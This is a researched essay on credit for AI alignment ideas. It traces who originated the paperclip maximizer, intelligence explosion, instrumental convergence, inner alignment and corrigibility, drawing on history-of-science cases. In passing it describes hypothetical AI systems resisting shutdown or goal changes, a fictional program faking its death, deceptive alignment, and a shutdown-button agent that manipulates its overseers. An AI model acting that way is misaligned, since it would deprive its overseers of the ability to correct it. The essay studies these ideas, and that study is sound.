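# Credit for AI alignment ideas: originators, popularizers and the writing of explainers

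## What does it mean to credit an idea to the wrong person?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the study of how this can fail. Some of its ideas first appear in papers, books, forum posts or talks, while others circulate in conversation and private documents before anyone publishes them. In *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?*, a thread on LessWrong, a public forum where much alignment discussion takes place, one participant judged that shared private documents had the best conversation overall. The participant explained that people who represent an organization or hold half-secret information have to think carefully before they write in public, and that even people with nothing to hide speak more easily among readers they trust. The first public statement of an alignment idea may therefore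 come some time after the idea itself, and from someone who heard it elsewhere.

Researchers give credit largely for being first, and they call this recognition priority. In this report, the originator of an idea is the first person on record as having stated it. A popularizer is someone whose later statement of the idea, name for it or example of it makes it widely known. Misattribution means crediting someone, deliberately or not, with a contribution that another person made first.

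### Five contributions

"She had the idea" can refer to at least five different achievements. She may have stated a claim in words others could use, argued for it, or named it. She may also have made it precise, with a definition or equation that let others test it or prove things about it, or demonstrated it with an observation or experiment. One person sometimes does all five.

The Kuiper Belt, the band of icy bodies beyond Neptune that includes Pluto, is named after Gerard Kuiper, but other people proposed it and showed that it exists. According to io9's *Stigler's Law*, Frederick Leonard proposed such a belt soon after Pluto was discovered in 1930, and David Jewitt and Jane Luu announced the first definitive evidence of it in 1992. Kuiper wrote in 1951 that a belt could have existed in the early solar system, but he was fairly sure that it had since gone.

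A name has a first appearance in print, and an experiment usually does too, but the first statement of an idea is harder to date. People who go looking can find vague anticipations of almost any idea, and the more loosely they define "the same idea", the earlier the originator they will find. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made a similar point when he remarked that "everything of importance has been said before by somebody who did not discover it." On that view, a person can state a claim without seeing what it is good for, and deserves little credit for the statement alone.

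A fair number of people would go further and say that the person who clearly established a discovery's significance has a better claim to it than the original discoverer, because without a champion both the discovery and its discoverer might have stayed in obscurity. Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, reports this view in *What's in a Name?* (1983), an essay on eponyms, which are terms formed from a person's name. He also gives the fitting example of a hereditary syndrome that J. Z. Laurence and R. C. Moon described in 1866, but that few people noticed until A. Biedl described it again in 1922. The mathematician John D. Cook similarly observes on his blog that credit goes to people who make an idea known, explain it well or apply it to a problem that others care about, and that people apparently value these services above being first.

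This argument has some merit, since Biedl did something that Laurence and Moon had not managed to do. But it only justifies crediting popularizers with popularizing, and a name alone doesn't show that the credit is limited to that. Physicians solved the problem here by calling the condition Laurence-Moon-Biedl syndrome. Economists have been less careful with Giffen's paradox, the observation that people may buy more of a good when its price rises. Anyone who meets the term in a textbook will assume that Robert Giffen stated the paradox, but Simon Gray published it before Giffen was born, and according to Garfield nobody had found any reference to it in Giffen's own writings. So whether a credit is wrong depends on what it is for, and readers often assume it is for more than the credited person did.

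### Plagiarism and independent rediscovery

Misattribution is about who ends up with the credit, whereas plagiarism is about what someone did to get it. HHS's *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), which revised the US government's regulations for the health research it funds, defines plagiarism as appropriating another person's ideas, processes, results or words without giving appropriate credit. The definition, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plagiarism* (2024), excludes "authorship or credit disputes", including disputes between former collaborators on a project. A finding of misconduct also requires that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Bloomberg Law's *HHS Federal Rule Change Clarifies Research Misconduct Proceedings* reports that the new definition of "recklessly" is indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification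 or plagiarism.

Misattribution often happens without anyone taking credit for someone else's idea, and a name can stick even when the person it refers to tries to correct it. A film passes the Bechdel test if it contains two women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The test is named after the cartoonist Alison Bechdel, but *“Stigler’s Law” Says Discoveries Usually Aren’t Named for Their Original Discoverers*, from the radio show A Way with Words, recounts how she has always tried to explain that her friend Liz Wallace came up with it. Similarly, io9 reports that the physicist Freeman Dyson repeatedly said the credit for Dyson spheres, hypothetical structures that a civilization might build around a star, belonged to the science fiction writer Olaf Stapledon.

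Independent rediscovery is a different case, in which two or more people reach the same idea without learning it from each other. M. M. Chediak described a hereditary disorder of the white blood cells in a French journal in 1952, and O. Higashi described it in a Japanese journal in 1954; the disorder now carries both names. The sociologist Robert K. Merton studied such cases in the early 1960s. His colleague and later wife, Harriet Zuckerman, recounts in *The Sociology of Science and the Garfield Effect* (2018) that he held them to be exceedingly frequent in science and thought that great scientists took part in many of them. She writes that Merton saw some benefit in the duplication, because it confirms the result and makes it more likely that somebody completes the work. Garfield thought of it more as waste, and one stated aim of his citation index was to prevent it or at least identify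 it.

One reason for this duplication is that researchers tend to read recent work and not look very far back. The statistician Stephen Stigler came to this conclusion after browsing in the University of Chicago library in the early 1970s, according to UChicago News' *The statistician in the library*. He found principles related to his own doctoral thesis in a mathematics journal from the 1920s, and nobody seemed to have remembered them.

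Someone who rediscovers an idea has done honest work and may well deserve credit for an argument or a demonstration, but crediting them alone with having been first is still misattribution. Rediscovery can look just like half-remembered borrowing. Publication dates show who published first, but not who had read or heard what. If a writer doesn't cite the originator, they may not have known of the earlier work, or they may have forgotten it or stolen from it. They may also have credited the idea to the writer they learned it from, which Merton called the palimpsestic syndrome. In fields where drafts circulate privately, such as alignment, publication dates are also a poor guide to who had the idea first.

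### The Matthew effect and Stigler's law

Two well-known generalizations describe how people misassign credit. The better supported is the Matthew effect, the tendency of eminent people to receive more credit than unknown people for comparable work. Merton introduced the term in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), drawing chiefly on interviews with Nobel laureates. He expected the effect mainly when people of very unequal reputation collaborate and when people of unequal rank independently make the same discovery. The name comes from a verse in the Gospel according to Matthew, "unto every one that hath shall be given."

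Zuckerman had conducted the interviews for her doctoral dissertation at Columbia University, speaking to four-fifths of the science laureates then living in the United States. Merton named her interviews as a basis of his paper in its first paragraph and cited her dissertation in many notes, but he published the paper under his name alone. When he reprinted it in 1973, he added a note saying that he had used so much of her material that the paper should clearly have had joint authorship. He repeated the admission in 1988 in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, adding that writing a paper does not necessarily justify calling oneself its sole author.

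People often describe this case as an example of the Matthew effect itself, and it roughly fits, because Merton was eminent in 1968 and Zuckerman had only recently finished her degree. But in the effect as Merton described it, readers see several names on a paper and remember the famous one. Here they saw only Merton's name, so the misallocation had already happened on the title page. The dates don't settle who deserves what, either. Merton had presented the central idea in a lecture in February 1964, a year before Zuckerman completed her dissertation, and the debt he later conceded was to her evidence.

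The five contributions are more distinct in the history of the Matthew effect than in that of the Kuiper Belt. The laureates stated the claim; one physicist told Zuckerman that the world tends to give the credit to people who are already famous. Zuckerman gathered the testimony that showed he was not alone in thinking so. Merton named the effect, argued for it, and worked out what it would do to scientific careers and to the spread of findings. In 1976 the historian of science Derek Price came about as close as anyone to making the claim precise, with a mathematical theory of how citations accumulate, which Zuckerman describes as a closely related idea. Later citation studies provided the demonstration. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, writes that they confirmed the skewed pattern, but that researchers disagree about what it means, since the most cited papers may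 simply be better.

Rossiter named the systematic under-recognition of women in science the "Matilda effect", after Matilda Joslyn Gage, a nineteenth-century American suffragist who described the pattern and is now little known. Rossiter had considered calling it the "Harriet effect", after Harriet Zuckerman, but decided that Zuckerman, by then a full professor at Columbia, was too well known.

The name "Matthew effect" is itself a questionable attribution. Soon after the 1968 paper appeared, Merton's colleague David Sills pointed out to him that the saying appears earlier in Mark, that Matthew almost certainly did not write the gospel that bears his name, and that the words are those of Jesus. Stigler took up the point in the 1980 paper in which he proposed Stigler's law of eponymy, which states that no scientific discovery bears the name of its original discoverer. One of his examples is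 "St. Matthew did not discover the Matthew effect." A more serious example is Laplace transforms, a tool for solving differential equations, which Joseph Lagrange apparently presented before Pierre-Simon Laplace had begun his scientific career.

Stigler wrote the paper for a volume of essays in Merton's honor. He told io9 that he hesitated when he was invited in 1979 because he knew Merton only through letters. Then he saw a connection between their work. Merton had written about multiple discoveries and about eponymy as one of the highest rewards in science, and Stigler had a collection of misapplied names and an explanation of why such mistakes should be common. "At that point the Law named itself," he recalled. He named the law after himself but credited the idea to Merton, so the law is an example of itself. The idea may not have originated with Merton either, since H. C. Kennedy had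 announced a similar "Boyer's law" for mathematics in 1972.

The Zuckerman case was an error that Merton came to regret. Stigler's was a deliberate joke and is not evidence for the law. As Cook observes, the law is false if taken literally, because some discoveries do carry the right name. The examples also do not show how common wrong names are, since people collected them because they fit the law. But Stigler's explanation does deserve to be taken seriously. Working scientists, not historians, hand out the names. They usually do so long after the discovery and far from where it happened, and they tend to honor a person's general merit more than any one achievement.

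If distance causes misattribution, faster communication should reduce it. Garfield made this argument in 1983. Ray Antley and David Bixler described a birth defect in 1975, a colleague named it after them in 1979, and the search tools of the day should have turned up any earlier report. By the same reasoning, misattribution should be fairly uncommon in alignment, since the field is young and much of its public record is online. But searches can't reach its private documents and conversations, which makes errors more likely. It is hard to guess which effect matters more without looking at cases.

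Stigler's law and the Matthew effect also don't always go together. Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good, is named after Thomas Gresham, a sixteenth-century merchant. Nicolaus Copernicus had described it in 1519, the year Gresham was born. The law is named after the wrong man by Stigler's standard, but Gresham is now much less famous than Copernicus. An originator can lose the credit to someone who was associated with the idea at the right moment, or who explained it better.

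None of these cases comes from AI alignment, and they leave two questions about the field open. The first is whether popularizers of alignment ideas take credit from the originators, and if so, for which of the five contributions. The second is whether expectations about credit change who writes explainers, texts whose main purpose is to make existing ideas understandable. Alignment relies on explainers, and people might be more willing to write them if they expect credit to go to whoever explains an idea well rather than to whoever publishes a new result first.

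## Who first thought of the paperclip maximizer?

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an AI system far more capable than any human, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The system doesn't hate people, but they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and their bodies contain atoms that could become paperclips. So it resists every attempt to change its goal and turns first the Earth, then whatever else it can reach, into paperclips. Alignment researchers use the example to argue that great intelligence doesn't guarantee goals humans would find worthwhile, and that a system with a harmless-sounding goal can still be deadly.

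Two people, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, have a serious claim to the idea. Bostrom, a philosopher, described it in 2003 while he was at Oxford. Yudkowsky was then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both are among the best-known writers in the field, so neither is an unknown overshadowed by someone famous. Much of the early discussion took place on mailing lists with public archives, so this should be among the easiest questions of credit in alignment to settle by date.

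### The record by date

The earliest known mention of the paperclips is in a message Yudkowsky sent on 11 March 2003 to Extropians, a mailing list about future technology. Writing about hostile AIs, he said he would be less disturbed if he expected them to have any attractive qualities beyond "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips." He didn't explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea. Elsewhere in the thread he gave AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, as an example of a system that would be extremely effective, permanently hostile and not conscious.

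On 29 May Yudkowsky again described a similar scenario, this time without paperclips, on SL4, a mailing list he had founded. Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, wanted AI systems to learn to value human happiness as it shows in faces, voices and body language. Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy that goal. The next day, Hibbard (2003) quoted and rejected the objection in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, arguing that a truly intelligent system would build a model of the world in which happiness is linked to family, health, freedom and meaningful work.

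Bostrom presented *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) at a conference in Baden-Baden, Germany, that ran from 28 July to 2 August. An archived copy of his homepage from 29 July doesn't list the paper, but one from 5 August does. In the paper, Bostrom uses paperclips twice, once as an example of a strange goal and once as an example of what could go wrong. He cites Yudkowsky for two other things but cites nobody for the paperclips.

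Fifteen years later the podcast host Sam Harris asked Yudkowsky whether Bostrom had originated the thought experiment or taken it from somebody else. "As far as I know, it's me," Yudkowsky replied, according to MIRI's transcript, *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), but he added that it could still be Bostrom. He said somebody had searched the archive of the list where he thought the idea had probably started, and if it did start there, he had been the first to say "paperclips". In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find his original message, which he thought he had sent to either Extropians or SL4. He remembered it describing a loss of control over an AI's goals that ended in tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. The March 2003 message doesn't mention molecules, so he was evidently looking for a different one.

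Much of this chronology comes from a 2026 forum comment in which a user passed on research by the AI model Claude. Claude found no sign that anyone had earned the $200, and no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003. It quoted Bostrom's paper accurately and correctly reported whom he cites. But it wrongly dated the earliest discussion of paperclips on SL4 to June 2004. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, was already discussing a "paperclip optimization process" there on 15 February, in reply to someone who had picked up the example from him. Claude missed this message, so it could have missed an earlier one. The person Yudkowsky was answering wrote "paper clips" as two words, which a search for the usual spelling would not find.

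### One idea or two?

In 2018, Yudkowsky objected to how people described the example's meaning as well as its origin. He told Harris that he had been answering somebody who said people have no business constraining things smarter than themselves, because whatever such things create will be worthwhile. He had replied that a powerful AI might end up with a "randomly rolled" goal that happened to be best satisfied by a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. As people retold the story, he said, it became one about a paperclip factory whose AI takes over the universe.

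He had two objections to the factory version. He argued that general-purpose AI will first come from a laboratory that is trying to build it, not unexpectedly from a factory's control system. He also argued that the people in that laboratory will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. In his view the difficulty is technical, because developers don't know how to give a system any particular goal and make it keep that goal. The system may therefore end up pursuing something worthless.

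Alignment researchers now distinguish outer alignment failures, in which developers specify the wrong goal, from inner alignment failures, in which the system acquires a different goal from the one they specified. By the usual account, Bostrom described an outer failure and Yudkowsky meant an inner one. If so, they used paperclips to illustrate two different ideas, and it would make little sense to ask which of them had "the" idea first.

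Bostrom's paper doesn't fit this account very well. He introduces the paperclips to show that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, and he calls the goal "something completely arbitrary", which is close to what Yudkowsky later said he had meant. Later in the paper, a well-meaning team of programmers building a superintelligence makes "a big mistake in designing its goal system", and it ends up with the goal of making paperclips. Nobody in the paper asks for paperclips, and Bostrom doesn't specify whether the programmers wrote down the wrong goal or failed to get the right goal into the machine. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't apply to the paper, but it is a reasonable one to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where an AI that manages production in a factory has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible.

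Yudkowsky's own early messages don't fit the account much better. In March 2003 he didn't say how the AI would come to want paperclips. In February 2004, in a discussion of whether copies of an AI in distant parts of space would keep sharing a goal, he remarked that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process". That sounds like a machine someone built to make paperclips, although he wasn't really trying to explain where its goal came from. The mannequins of May 2003 give his memory some support, since they are tiny objects that satisfy a goal in a way nobody wanted. But people had chosen what to train that system on, so the goal wasn't random. The evidence that he originally meant a random goal is what he has said since 2018. He may well be right, but people's memories of what they meant fifteen years ago tend to shift toward what they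 think now.

The 2003 texts use the same example for the same idea, that a very intelligent system could devote itself to something worthless. The two versions that people now contrast are later elaborations. Bostrom published the factory version, and the molecular version is Yudkowsky's, though nobody can say when he first stated it.

If the idea is defined more loosely, as the danger that the paperclip example illustrates, the credit probably belongs to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky rather than to either of them. The 2003 edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentions his earlier suggestion that a program trying to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might take over all the resources of Earth to build more powerful computers. Minsky's point is a little different because his program has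 a respectable goal, but the danger is the same.

### How the credit moved

The LessWrong wiki has given three different accounts of who first thought of the paperclip maximizer. According to the page's revision history, it originally said "First described by Bostrom (2003)". An editor then changed this to say that the idea was first discussed in conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom, around 2003. The same edit renamed the concept "squiggle maximizer" and added a note that many people had misunderstood the original lesson. A later edit removed the conversations and said that Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on the Extropians list.

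The two changes of credit happened quickly. A copy of the page catalogued as *paperclip maximizer* (2022) still credits Bostrom, and the wiki text was last edited on 5 April 2023. Yudkowsky made his $200 offer in that period, and his public statements may have prompted the changes, since the note on the original lesson refers to what he "has since stated". The edit log of *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* on the Alignment Forum, a sister site that shares the wiki, lists two consecutive edits by Raymond Arnold whose sizes match the two changes, so he may have moved the credit from Bostrom to Yudkowsky in two steps.

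In the version online in April 2026, LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)* credits Yudkowsky but quotes Bostrom's paper to describe the takeover, without naming him beside the quotation. A copy on the Alignment Forum in October 2025 still listed Bostrom's paper first in its references. The sentence crediting Yudkowsky with first mentioning a "squiggle maximizer" on Extropians in 2003 is also inaccurate, because he mentioned paperclips. The editors changed the name and the meaning along with the attribution, which makes it harder for a reader to learn what anyone wrote in 2003.

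Not everyone on LessWrong had credited Bostrom. The same page links to a July 2011 post titled "Robopocalypse author cites Yudkowsky's paperclip scenario". The credit to Bostrom lasted longer outside the forum. In late 2023 or after, an article in a widely read online encyclopedia still presented the paperclip maximizer as a thought experiment that Bostrom described in 2003, without mentioning Yudkowsky in that passage. By the end of 2026 the article named both men and put Yudkowsky's message first. It still describes an AI programmed to make paperclips, which is the version Yudkowsky rejects and which isn't in Bostrom's paper either. Another page of the encyclopedia, a list of things called "paper clip", still calls the maximizer Bostrom's thought experiment.

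### Who had it first?

There are three possible explanations. On the documents alone, Yudkowsky came first. His March message predates the conference by about twenty weeks, and no earlier mention is known. He also remembers inventing the example, and the occasion he described to Harris fits the message fairly well, since in March he seems to have been answering somebody who expected a superior machine to have good qualities. But his casual mention of paperclips leaves some doubt. He may have just picked a silly product, but people also mention things in passing when they expect their readers to know them already. In that case, the example was older than the message and could have come from anyone.

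The case for Bostrom depends on the delay between writing and presenting. Authors submit conference papers months in advance, so he could have had a draft with paperclips in it before 11 March. One forum user suggested that Yudkowsky left his example unexplained because he was alluding to Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky would then have to have seen or heard about the paper more than four months before it was public. This is possible, since the two men moved in the same circles, but there's no sign that it happened. Bostrom's reference list dates one of Yudkowsky's works to 2003, so he was probably still working on the list that year, though this doesn't date the paragraph about paperclips. His website says the text there is a "slightly revised" version of the printed one. The archived copies from August 2003 to April 2004 are identical to each other, but they don't show what he submitted to the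 conference.

Claude's report leaned towards independent rediscovery because the two men used the same object to illustrate different failures. That argument is weak, because the 2003 texts differ less than the report assumed, and because someone who borrows an example often adapts it. Paperclips are a natural choice for a pointless product, but so are buttons, staples and thumbtacks. The two men belonged to a small community and chose the same object within five months, and one was citing the other's work, so it seems more likely that the example passed between them or that both heard it from a third person. The wiki's sentence about conversations made much the same claim, but it had no source and the editors soon removed it. The only dated conversation, when Bostrom was a guest in SL4's online chat on 18 September 2003, came too late to matter because his paper was already out.

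If the originator is the first person on record, it is Yudkowsky, unless someone finds an earlier text. The record doesn't settle who thought of the example first. Bostrom did more than popularize it, because his paper is the first known text to describe the machine resisting changes to its goal and turning the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, which is most of what people now remember. Neither his paper nor the passage in Yudkowsky's March message contains the name "paperclip maximizer", so a third person may have coined it.

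If the message Yudkowsky is looking for turned up with a date before March 2003, it would strengthen his claim to be first and could confirm what he originally meant. A dated draft of Bostrom's paper from before 11 March would reverse the order of the documents. The printed proceedings would show whether the paperclips were in the paper he submitted or only in the revised text on his website. None of these would show whether one man got the example from the other. That would require their private correspondence from 2002 and early 2003, or an account from Bostrom of where he got the paperclips.

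## Which other alignment ideas are credited to a later writer?

The paperclip maximizer had two famous claimants, each of whom had done part of the work. Six other ideas that alignment researchers regularly use give a broader picture. Each has a standard text that people cite for it and at least one earlier text that contains some of the same thought. The standard text always contributed something, so the question is whether people credit it for that contribution or for something older.

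### The right person and the wrong date

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which machines design successively better machines until human intelligence is left far behind. The usual source for the idea is the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

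Good had made the main point more than six years earlier, in a lecture at an IBM laboratory on 17 December 1958. In the printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he imagined setting a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to work on designing an even better one. He wrote that an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and that it might lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, he thought, would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The 1965 paper added the definition, the argument that a machine that surpasses us at everything would also surpass us at designing machines, and the full name, "intelligence explosion". The earlier text is arguably better on alignment, because in it Good wanted people to choose the machine's aim, whereas in 1965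 he merely hoped the machine would be docile.

He didn't claim to be the only person to have thought of it. Beside the phrase "intelligence explosion" he cited three of his own earlier works, the oldest a 1951 review of a book by the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree. He also remarked that it was curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

Several scientists had come close to the idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, quotes lectures John von Neumann gave at the University of Illinois in December 1949. Von Neumann said that automata below a critical size can only produce simpler automata, but above it the process can become "explosive", with each automaton producing others more complex and capable than itself. Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip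 our feeble powers". In 1952 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch described a machine that could learn, and could therefore build other machines better adapted to their environment than it was.

Good may not have got the idea from von Neumann, even though he used von Neumann's terms "explosion" and "critical size" in his 1959 report and cited a different work by von Neumann. Von Neumann's lectures didn't appear in print until 1966, and the vocabulary of chain reactions was common knowledge after Hiroshima. Turing had already compared minds to atomic piles in 1950. Most of the ideas were in circulation by 1952, and Good seems to have been the one who combined them.

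Later popularizers credited Good. Vinge quotes his definition in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the 1993 essay that made the idea widely known. Yudkowsky begins his technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* with the same paragraph, and Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that Good might have been the first to set out the essentials. Reference works also credit Good, but they date the idea to his 1965 paper rather than 1959. Examples are History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* and *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology. The chronology adds that he wrote the paper in 1965, although Good's own note dates the final version to May 1964. The mistake about the origin is easy to understand, since the 1959 passage is on the last page of text in a company research report about artificial neurons, while the 1965 paragraph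 comes near the start of a paper in a widely held book series.

*Timeline of AI safety* credits Vinge with introducing the term "technological singularity" in 1993. But Vinge himself reports that von Neumann had used "singularity" in the 1950s, according to a paraphrase by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Von Neumann was apparently referring to ordinary technical progress, and Vinge gave the word its current association with superhuman intelligence.

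### Who made the general claim?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. An early illustration is Marvin Minsky's example of a program that takes over the Earth's resources to work on the Riemann hypothesis. The Russell and Norvig textbook gives no date for the example, but Yudkowsky (2001) recounted in a mailing-list message, *Marvin Minsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky*, that Minsky raised it in a talk in the fall of 2000 at an event run by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization. Yudkowsky was writing to correct rumors that the two men had clashed at the event. In his telling, the AI converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

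Yudkowsky called the scenario the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" and mentioned that his forthcoming paper would credit it to Minsky. Anyone who names another person's idea should credit its originator in this way. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum's wiki, says the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky. Yudkowsky was more certain of this a few months after hearing the talk.

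Parts of the idea are much older. lukeprog quotes a 1970 paper in which Good explained why people couldn't rely on switching off the power. The machine could recommend who should operate it, suggest paying them well, choose older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs, and eventually replace them with robots. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program tries to preserve itself, gathers computing resources and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. lukeprog calls these "convergent instrumental subgoals", a phrase from Bostrom's later work, which makes the novel sound closer to the later thesis than it probably is. The novel shows one program trying to survive but doesn't claim that nearly every program would. Minsky's example is closer, because nobody would expect a mathematics problem to require the solar system, but it is still about one goal.

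The general claim came from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Such systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. Self-improving systems would try to clarify their goals and express them as utility functions, which assign a number to every outcome, and would then protect those functions. An agent judges every possible change by its current goal, and by that standard it usually does worse if its future self has a different goal.

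Bostrom gave the claim its present name in a 2012 paper, *The Superintelligent Will*. He argued that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many kinds of intelligent agent will probably pursue them. His version is more careful than Omohundro's because he calls the conclusion only probable and states what it depends on. In 2016 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares put the argument into a mathematical model.

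People usually credit instrumental convergence to Omohundro, Bostrom or both, and this is mostly fair. The February 2022 version of the encyclopedia article *Instrumental convergence* credits Minsky with the example, Omohundro with the list of drives and Bostrom with the thesis. But some sources wrongly credit Omohundro with Bostrom's term "goal-content integrity." Omohundro wrote about AI systems preserving their utility functions, and Bostrom later gave the idea that name. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) treats the term as Omohundro's, and the encyclopedia article also puts it on his list.

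The history of inner alignment looks similar, with a shorter gap. The standard source is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors. They describe training as a search for a model that scores well on some objective, which they call the base objective. The search may settle on a model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The inner alignment problem is that the mesa-objective may differ from the base objective.

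Yudkowsky had described much of this, probably in 2016, on Arbital, a website for explanations that he helped found. He called the inner systems "optimization daemons". His main example was natural selection, which optimized apes for reproduction until they became humans, who are themselves optimizers and often want things other than reproduction. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, wrote two forum posts about daemons in February 2017. The LessWrong wiki traces a similar idea to a message that Wei Dai, a computer engineer active in these discussions, sent to the SL4 mailing list at the end of 2003.

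*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) contributed names and definitions, and the definitions made it possible to ask new questions. For example, the paper points out that even if a base objective would make a system accept correction, the mesa-objective might not. It also describes deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well during training so that its developers won't change its goals. Bostrom had called a closely related danger the "treacherous turn" in 2014, and the program in Ryan's 1977 novel had played dead.

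It is correct to cite Hubinger and his co-authors for defining inner alignment, but not for noticing the problem. The case is also a counterexample to the theory that the more memorable version of an idea gets adopted. "Daemon" is much easier to remember than "mesa-optimizer", but researchers adopted "mesa-optimizer", most likely because it came with a paper they could cite and a definition they could use. Hubinger and his co-authors took the prefix from Joe Cheal, a trainer in neuro-linguistic programming who had proposed "mesa" as the opposite of "meta".

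### Who chose the words?

Good took names seriously. In his 1959 report he listed the main contributions of Frank Rosenblatt, the psychologist who developed the perceptron, an early kind of neural network. The first was that Rosenblatt had "selected a good name" and obtained a lot of publicity, which had brought in $100,000 for future work. Good also reported a claim by the mathematician Norbert Wiener that a famous 1943 model of the neuron by McCulloch and Walter Pitts was based on Wiener's unpublished work. Good therefore called it "the McCulloch-Pitts or Wiener model", but Wiener's name for it did not come into common use.

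The word "corrigibility" has a better-documented origin. In May 2014 Yudkowsky asked on Facebook for help naming a concept, and Robert Miles, now best known for his videos explaining AI safety, suggested "Corrigible Reasoning". He gave the dictionary meaning of "corrigible" (capable of being corrected or reformed) and said that AI systems that failed the test would be incorrigible. On 18 October, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced research on a new problem area "we call corrigibility". The version of the announced paper on MIRI's website has no acknowledgments, and neither it nor the announcement mentions Miles.

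Years later Yudkowsky objected to a forum post that credited Miles with the word. He remembered coining it himself after some brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop, but added that his memory for such things was worryingly fallible. Another participant was 94 percent confident that it had come from the Facebook thread, and someone eventually found the comment. Yudkowsky thanked them and agreed that Miles had invented the word, but pointed out that inventing a concept is different from naming it. His honest mistake is also a reason to be cautious about what he remembers of the paperclips.

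Most researchers cite "Corrigibility", by Soares and colleagues, for the concept, and it deserves the credit. "Corrigibility" defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or assists outside correction, and lists four requirements. The agent must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, must not manipulate or deceive its programmers, should repair its safety measures or report when they break, and must make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too. I. J. Good had worried about the off switch in 1970, but he hadn't asked what sort of goal would leave a machine with no reason to protect itself.

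The paper makes part of this precise with a toy problem. An agent takes an action, the programmers press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Its normal goal is a utility function U_N, and a second function, U_S, rewards shutting down when the programmers press the button. If that reward is too small, the agent will accept a loss to stop them from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get them to press the button, perhaps by behaving badly.

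One of the co-authors, Stuart Armstrong, had proposed a way to balance the two, called utility indifference. In the paper's version, when the button has been pressed the agent receives U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action, a:

f(a) = E[U_N, if nobody presses; a] − E[U_S, if somebody presses; a]

Here E is the expected value. The correction subtracts the value the agent expects from shutting down and adds the value it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed, and won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

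Soares and colleagues then prove that this isn't good enough. Before it sees whether anyone has pressed the button, the agent acts as though nobody ever will. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machinery stop on command. It also has a reason to arrange for the button to be pressed when the news is bad. Suppose it gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent calculates that it will get 10 and builds the arm. Soares and colleagues conclude that nobody has a solution yet.

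Later researchers use these definitions and proofs. For example, *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* cites the paper for the definition and for the problem of agents that build incorrigible successors. The error is only about who coined the word, and it is easy to avoid. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2017 that he believed Yudkowsky had introduced the concept to AI and Miles had named it.

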